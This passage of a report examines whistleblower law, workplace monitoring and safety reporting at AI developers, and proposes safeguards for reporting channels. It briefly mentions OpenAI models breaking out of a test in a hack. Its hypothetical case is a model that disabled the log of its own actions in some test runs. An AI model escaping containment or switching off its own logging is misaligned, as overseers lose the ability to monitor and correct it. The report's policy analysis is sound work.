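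Anthropic published its own policy about a year later. It had already made some commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing dangerous models. Staff could anonymously report violations to the officer in charge of the framework, and reports about that officer's own conduct could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that such a clause existed. OpenAI's agreements had allegedly stopped people from raising safety concerns publicly, and its former staff had been reluctant to discuss the agreements at all.

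Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article on Congress with Sayidali and Ganz, runs a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies. He also wants them to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to those reports. OpenAI had not agreed to do this when Anthropic was about to publish its policy. These figures would be more informative than the policies. For example, if a company of 3,000 people received no reports through its channel in two years, that would suggest that staff didn't trust the channel or had never heard of it. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. One AI company, which Koch did not name, sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

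A company policy is also easier to change than a statute. The company's most reliable commitments are those in its contracts, because a former employee can ask a court to enforce them.

### A regulator, a journalist and an outside researcher

The recipient often decides the outcome. In this table, "yes" assumes that the report meets the law's other conditions:

| Law | Regulator | Journalist | Outside researcher | Stops the employer from tracing the reporter? |
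|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | Not expressly, but the internal channel must allow anonymity |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, usually after notifying the employer | No | No | No |
| Trade-secret immunity | Yes | No | No | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | The SEC only | No | No | Possibly, if tracing impedes a report |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes | As a last resort or in an emergency | Rarely | Partly, through the duty of confidentiality |
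| UK law | Yes, within its remit | Under strict conditions | Under the same conditions | No |

In the EU, a researcher is protected if she goes to a journalist after reporting to the authorities, provided they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. She can go at once if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority is colluding with the company. In the UK, she would normally have to show that she had already told her employer or a regulator, or had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and that going to the press was reasonable. She also must not do it for personal gain. In the United States, labour law is often her best protection if she speaks to the press, but it mainly covers what she says about her workload.

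An outside researcher might be the most useful person to ask whether a test result is alarming, because few officials can judge this. The Right to Warn letter called for an independent expert organisation partly for this purpose, but none of these laws gives such an organisation any special status. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he later said in an interview that the company's stated reason was a leak. By his account, he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his internal concerns had led to the dismissal.

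An employee who needs an expert opinion would do better to start with a lawyer, because trade-secret immunity covers a confidential conversation with a lawyer about a suspected violation. The immunity also covers disclosures that reach an official "indirectly", which might protect an expert who helps prepare the report. A cautious lawyer would still let the expert see as little as possible.

### Looking for the reporter

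Most of these laws forbid a company from punishing the person who made a report, but not from finding out who she is. Suppose the California attorney general writes to the company about the power-grid test, and only six people had seen the result. The security team can check within an hour which of them had recently opened the file or searched for the attorney general's address. SB 53 does not expressly forbid such a check. An employee could argue that the company's internal channel is not anonymous if the company traces the people who use it, but this argument would not help someone who had gone straight to the attorney general.

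Once the company knows which employee made the report, a manager who wants her to leave can wait four months and find another reason to dismiss her. To win a retaliation case, she normally has to show that the company knew or suspected that she had made the report. A record that someone searched her messages the day after the letter arrived would be strong evidence of this. Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against people whom the employer merely believes have made a report or may make one, so a company that dismisses the wrong person based on a software ranking could still be liable.

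The SEC's rule might go further. In 2022 the agency penalised David Hansen, a co-founder of the fraud-detection company NS8, after an employee raised concerns that the company was exaggerating its customer numbers. According to the SEC, Hansen and the chief executive removed the employee's access to company systems, and Hansen used an administrator's account to get into the employee's work computer. He settled without admitting the findings. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce objected that the order did not explain how these actions had kept the employee from contacting the agency, so the case is weak authority for a general ban on searches.

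In Europe, the person who handles reports is not allowed to tell the security team who made a report or share information that could identify them. The directive is less clear about a security team that works out the person's identity from its own logs. A court might treat that as hindering reports. The employer might also breach data-protection law, because it would have trouble showing a legitimate interest in identifying someone whose report was lawful. The company could reply that it was looking for a spy and didn't know the disclosure was lawful. That defence would be plausible if the company learned of the disclosure from a newspaper article, but much less so if it learned of it from a letter from the AI Office.

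In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a senior employee he had hired. He had asked the bank's security team to identify the writer, but they failed. The regulators acted under conduct rules for senior bankers, not whistleblower law, and AI executives have no equivalent rules.

The US government bans its own insider-threat programmes from looking for protected disclosures, a stricter rule than any of these laws. A legislature could apply the same rule to AI developers in a sentence or two. Enforcing it would be harder, because a company investigating a theft could still identify a whistleblower. The rule would have to require investigators to stop if that happened and to keep the whistleblower's name from everyone who manages her.

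## Whether monitored staff still raise safety concerns

A ban on looking for whistleblowers helps only if somebody makes a report, and an employee who expects the company to trace her may decide not to. This is a chilling effect: people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear surveillance or punishment. The claim that monitoring has this effect on safety warnings at AI developers has four parts:

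1. Staff believe the company could identify whoever makes a report.
2. They expect punishment, or a reputation as a leaker.
3. They therefore say nothing, or take the concern outside the company.
4. Some of the lost reports would have made a difference.

No published study has tested this whole sequence at an AI developer. Evidence for its separate parts comes mostly from other workplaces and a few public disputes, most of them at OpenAI.

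### What staff expect

Employees' beliefs about monitoring affect whether they raise safety concerns more than the company's actual monitoring does. People who assume the company reads all their private messages may stay silent even if it has never opened one.

AI staff have some reason to think their employer could identify them if they raised concerns anonymously. OpenAI has reportedly used ChatGPT to find leakers, and AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites this as a reminder that a company can sometimes identify an anonymous source. AIWI has been surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about what stops them from speaking up, and it tells anyone who opens the survey on a work device to switch to another device first. It was still recruiting respondents in June 2026 and does not appear to have published any results, so there are no figures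 for how many AI staff think their employer could identify them.

*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a 2025 appeal by the same group, quotes one insider who doesn't know the company's reporting procedures well and says "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expects "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channel, rather than dismissal. The group did not say how many people it interviewed, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a whistleblowing charity. But the first insider's discomfort is easy to understand, because even looking up the whistleblowing policy on a monitored laptop leaves a record.

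HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at ordinary companies. About 30% of employees felt unsafe telling their employer about harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, while 90% of executives thought their staff were comfortable raising such concerns. Executives who design a monitoring programme may therefore underestimate how threatening it seems to staff.

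The fear of retaliation has some basis. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases, and whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43% to 57%. (The ranges reflect cases with missing information.) Fear of retaliation had discouraged more than 40% of the whistleblowers from speaking up. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is biased because it contains only famous people who did speak up. A report that a manager quietly acted on would not make such a list, so the true rate of retaliation is probably lower. The share of people discouraged by fear could well be higher, since the sample excludes those who stayed silent because of it.

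### Silence without software

Evidence that surveillance changes behaviour is easier to find outside the workplace. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs around June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures made US government surveillance widely known. He reported that views fell from about 3 million a month to about 2.2 million within two months, even though reading the articles was legal. But readers lost little by skipping an article, whereas a researcher who withholds a warning may think lives depend on it, so the size of the drop can't be used to estimate the effect on safety reports.

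People keep quiet at work even when nobody is recording them. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and finance, and 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a troublemaker. Monitoring may add to this fear.

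AI staff also have reasons for silence that are unrelated to monitoring. In 2024, staff at leading developers privately shared safety concerns with Gladstone AI, a company writing a report for the US State Department. Many expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. Staff with unvested shares also have money at stake, and ending monitoring would not remove either concern.

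Fear does not always keep staff silent. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which drew on accounts from a dozen employees, reports that staff at several developers discussed his resignation in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and that some pressed top executives for a pause. That autumn 1,386 people signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading developers, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. But regulators need staff to report specific test results, and reporting one that only six people have seen is much riskier than signing a petition with a thousand others.

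Some staff raise their concerns outside the company. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers first went to someone outside the organisation, and by their last report more than 80% had done so. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people inside AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists. In November 2026, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for a story about dangerous unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. These cases are consistent with the chilling argument, which predicts that frightened staff will go around the company, but they are equally consistent with staff trying the company first and getting no answer.

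Even a small chilling effect can matter if few people know about a danger. As a hypothetical example, suppose each person who sees an alarming result independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, and monitoring lowers this to 20%. If ten people have seen the result, the chance that nobody reports it rises from 3% to 11%. If need-to-know rules have limited it to three people, the chance rises from 34% to 51%. In practice, three people on one team probably share the same fears, which makes it more likely that none of them will report it. A company that restricts a finding to a handful of staff therefore has more reason than others to make sure those few can raise concerns.

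### Leopold Aschenbrenner

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI to work on controlling future AI systems. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo on the company's security, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview with Patel, he said he first showed it to a few colleagues and members of the leadership, most of whom called it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, the leadership was unhappy that he had gone to the board. He said human resources gave him an official warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

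In the spring of 2024, an OpenAI lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner. He says the lawyer asked about his views on AI progress and government involvement, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done during the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI then searched what he called his "digital artifacts" and found the brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers months before. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. It also cited a private message to a colleague and complained that he had not been forthcoming about whom he had shared the document with. He says he had forgotten. He also says the company told him it was dismissing him rather than warning him because he had already been warned over the memo.

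OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported at the time. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security. The article, from the New York Times, described a hacker who had broken into an internal discussion forum early in 2023. Bourgeois said OpenAI had told its board about this incident before Aschenbrenner joined, according to CryptoSlate. Aschenbrenner says the incident that alarmed him came after his memo, so either the two sides mean different incidents or one of them has the order wrong.

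Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI dismissed him. He says the company questioned him first and only afterwards found the document, which he had shared openly from his work account. He also says that colleagues shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time. If he is right, a search of a year of anyone's messages at such a company would probably turn up something similar, and the choice of whose messages to search would largely determine who gets dismissed, even if every rule the company cites is real.

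Aschenbrenner's case is weaker evidence that monitored staff stay silent. He complained to colleagues, executives and directors, and later on a podcast with a large audience. He also turned down nearly $1 million in equity rather than sign an exit agreement. Any chilling effect would have been on others who saw what happened to him.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers around the beginning of October 2026: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's own models broke out of a test. Korbak was the main technical contact at OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks and had been allowed to examine the company's records. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.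 "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired safety researchers had described in an open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it never dismisses anyone for raising them. In their letter, the three denied being the source of an article in The Information. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and top executives, and that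 Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

They wrote that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They were well placed to hear this from friends, but they were also parties to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed the colleagues.

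OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish, but the effect on other staff depends on what they can infer, and they can't infer much. If employees know that a colleague lost a job for sending model code to a friend, they can avoid doing that, but if they know only that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information and contacts with METR, they may stop answering METR's emails. A company could reduce this uncertainty without discussing anyone's case by giving all staff a list of what they may tell outside evaluators and naming someone who can approve other disclosures within a day.

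Self-censorship of this kind would undermine one of the main proposals for checking AI developers, which is to have outsiders review whether companies follow their own safety rules. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) recommend such reviews in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, but they expect some staff to withhold or alter what they tell reviewers. Staff may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking will change anything or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They may also want to protect a launch or a share price that benefits the whole team. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions on what staff may disclose. They also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have kept from their managers.

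Security staff can see who took part in a private interview, how long it lasted and what it covered if the invitation is in a shared calendar and the reviewer sends follow-up questions by company email.

### Warnings that management received

Some OpenAI employees warned top executives and the board about security for years, beginning before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV. The employees argued that foreign governments could get hold of the company's technology relatively easily. For example, anyone with access to the code could see details of many unrelated projects, and the company did not regularly review the security of the tools researchers use to test new models. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

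OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. By then, outside researchers using an Anthropic model had broken into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared code.

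Months before the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to keep the release on time, and the employees said no extra protections followed, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes all such reports seriously.

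Monitoring did not keep the staff quiet in either case. They spoke to the right people, who had other priorities, so protecting the reporting channel would not have helped. It might have helped to require executives to answer a warning in writing, with reasons, before a launch could go ahead, and to send a copy to the board.

Ignored warnings also make it harder to tell whether monitoring caused later silence. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. An engineer who has seen two colleagues' warnings ignored may decide not to report a concern, and outsiders can't tell whether she stayed silent for that reason or out of fear.

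### The case for keeping records

The New York Times could report the ignored warnings with some confidence because its journalists had seen the emails. If the two employees had raised the matter only in conversation, executives could have denied it or forgotten it. A record of what an employee reported, when, and who read it protects the employee in a later dispute and makes it harder for managers to claim ignorance. The record is most useful if the employee keeps a copy, because the company controls the archive and may delete messages on a schedule.

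Open discussion among staff also creates a security risk, because a frank internal debate about a model's weaknesses would be very useful to an outside spy. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 got details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. In October 2026, a security start-up said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models.

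Safety reports can contain dangerous information. A researcher who wants to prove that a model helps with cyberattacks may attach the attack, and a journalist's inbox is not a secure place for it. Sending the report to specialist reviewers is safer but still carries some risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A company is entitled to insist that the working details stay in a controlled system, provided it doesn't use this to stop the warning.

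Executives also have a selfish reason to build a good internal channel. According to Transformer, such channels could resolve problems before frustrated staff take documents elsewhere. Nobody has measured whether this works at AI developers. But *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that three-quarters of people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for reporting violations had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. A company that responds well at that stage may prevent a leak.

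### What happened in the US government

The US government has tried to monitor staff while protecting whistleblowing for longer than any AI company has, and its rules are good on paper. They ban the use of insider-threat programmes to look for lawful disclosures. A presidential directive of October 2012, PPD-19, also forbids reprisals against intelligence staff who report through approved channels, and this covers taking away their security clearances.

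Whistleblower protection has been less impressive in practice. In 2014 Senator Chuck Grassley told the Senate about a briefing by the head of the FBI's insider-threat programme. According to Grassley, the official said that whistleblowers had nothing to worry about because they would register as whistleblowers, and the programme would then know to avoid them. Employees would therefore have had to identify themselves to the programme to avoid its scrutiny.

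An unpublished review by the intelligence community's inspector general, reported by The Daily Beast in 2018, covered 190 complaints of reprisal at six agencies. The agencies had decided only one complaint in the whistleblower's favour, after 742 days. Many of the other complaints may have been unfounded, but an analyst who heard those figures would be unwise to rely on the directive.

The most detailed case comes from an unclassified setting, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Five FDA scientists had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. In 2010 the agency suspected them of leaking confidential information and installed software on their computers that recorded keystrokes and screens. The software collected about 80,000 pages of material, including messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. In 2014 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department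 concluded that the agency had reasonable grounds for concern, but had not first properly assessed with its lawyers whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate and lawful.

By then the department had adopted a better rule, which required any monitoring of a particular employee's computer to be authorised in writing, to have stated grounds and to be as narrow as its purpose allowed. The FDA's investigators had started with a plausible suspicion of a leak and five employees in mind, and nobody had been responsible for asking what else the software would collect.

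### Separating the investigation from the report

An AI developer could build that question into its systems. Five safeguards would cover most of the ground:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A reporting channel that security staff can't search | Tracing someone through the report itself | Tracing through file access or earlier arguments |
| An outside recipient | Managers burying a report about themselves | The recipient may lack expertise, or suffer a breach |
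| Written grounds and a second approval before anyone reads messages | Fishing for something to use against a critic | A second approver who signs everything |
| A log of searches that outsiders can audit | Secret or repeated searches of the same people | Searches made outside the logged system |
| Notice afterwards to the people searched | Permanent uncertainty about who has read what | Harm done before the notice arrives |

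A reporting channel that runs on the company's own login system is not anonymous, since administrators can see who opened it. Staff need to be able to reach it from a personal phone without signing in. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, the Right to Warn letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process. Verifiability is the difficult part, because employees must be able to check the anonymity without trusting the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% for speak-up culture because it mentions a policy for raising concerns but does not guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation.

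Limits on an unsearchable channel can address the objection security staff will raise, that it is ideal for stealing secrets. The channel could accept only a few pages of text and reject attachments. Reporters could refer to a test by its run number, which means nothing outside the company, and an authorised reviewer would then look up the result on the company's own systems. Someone could still type in a trade secret, but this would be of little use to a thief because the message would go only to a single vetted recipient.

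Staff could take safety concerns to a board committee, a regulator or an independent body. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* mentions a company's board and a designated government entity as options. A board committee can easily get the evidence, but it is less independent because it also approves launch dates. A regulator is independent but may not understand the evidence. Beri and Baker would add staff who can advise people before they report, since many are unsure whether what they have seen counts as a violation.

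Requiring a second person to approve a search works only if that person has nothing to gain from it. The head of security should not ask the deputy head, for example. A lawyer who reports to independent directors would be better. The request should name the suspected offence, the people, the dates and the search terms. In an emergency, such as when someone is copying model weights out of the company, security staff should be able to act at once and get approval afterwards, within a day.

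The search log is far more useful when the outside recipient also holds the list of people who have made reports. Suppose security staff read the messages of 2% of employees each year. Among 20 people who had made reports, one would expect them to have searched none, or perhaps one. If they had searched five, an auditor with both the log and the list would see that something was wrong, without telling the company who any of the 20 were. The company couldn't run this check itself, because it isn't supposed to know their names.

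US wiretapping law provides a precedent for telling people afterwards that they were monitored. It generally requires the authorities to notify the person named in an order within 90 days of the order's end, unless a judge agrees to a delay. A company could follow the same timetable and allow extensions while a spy investigation continues. None of the leading AI developers appears to have published rules covering all five safeguards, though some may have unpublished rules covering a few of them.

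### One report at two companies

A tester at a developer with 3,000 staff finds that an unreleased model turned off the log of its own actions in 3 of 200 runs, when tasks were going badly. Six people can see the result, and the launch is nine days away. Her manager thinks it is a fluke, and they argue about it on Slack.

At a company without the safeguards, the tester fills in the concerns form on her work laptop, which signs her in by name. The form goes to the legal team, and a lawyer asks her manager for his view. On Friday a newspaper prints the launch date and mentions that some staff are uneasy. Security staff search everyone's messages for the source of the leak. The tester's report and her arguments on Slack match the article most closely, so an analyst reads her last six months of messages. She wasn't the source, but in July she had sent a draft test plan to an outside researcher,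 something several colleagues also do. The company dismisses her for mishandling confidential information and tells the staff only that. The model launches on time. After the dismissal, none of the other five people who saw the result mentions the three runs again.

At a company with the safeguards, the employee writes to the outside recipient from her own phone, gives the run numbers and gets a dated receipt. The recipient's reviewer asks the company for the records of 40 tests, so that the request doesn't reveal which one she reported. On Monday the reviewer tells the board's safety committee that three runs are too few to judge, and the committee orders 2,000 more. If the behaviour is real and as common as it looked, it should appear about 30 times. It appears 26 times, and the company delays the launch by three weeks while engineers work on the problem.

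The newspaper article comes out on the same Friday here too. The head of security asks to search all staff messages for signs of unease about the model. The approving lawyer refuses because unease is not an offence, but allows a search that starts from the launch date. Forty people had opened the launch plan, not including the tester. Investigators check those forty people's messages to outside addresses over two weeks and find that a member of the events team had forwarded the plan to a friend. Within 90 days, all forty receive a notice that their messages were searched, and why.

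The tester still risks retaliation. Her manager remembers the argument on Slack, and he can tell from the order for 2,000 more runs that somebody complained. No reporting channel can conceal her identity when she is one of six people and has already objected openly. If he moves her to a worse job in the spring, she will need the dated receipt to show that she made her report before the move.
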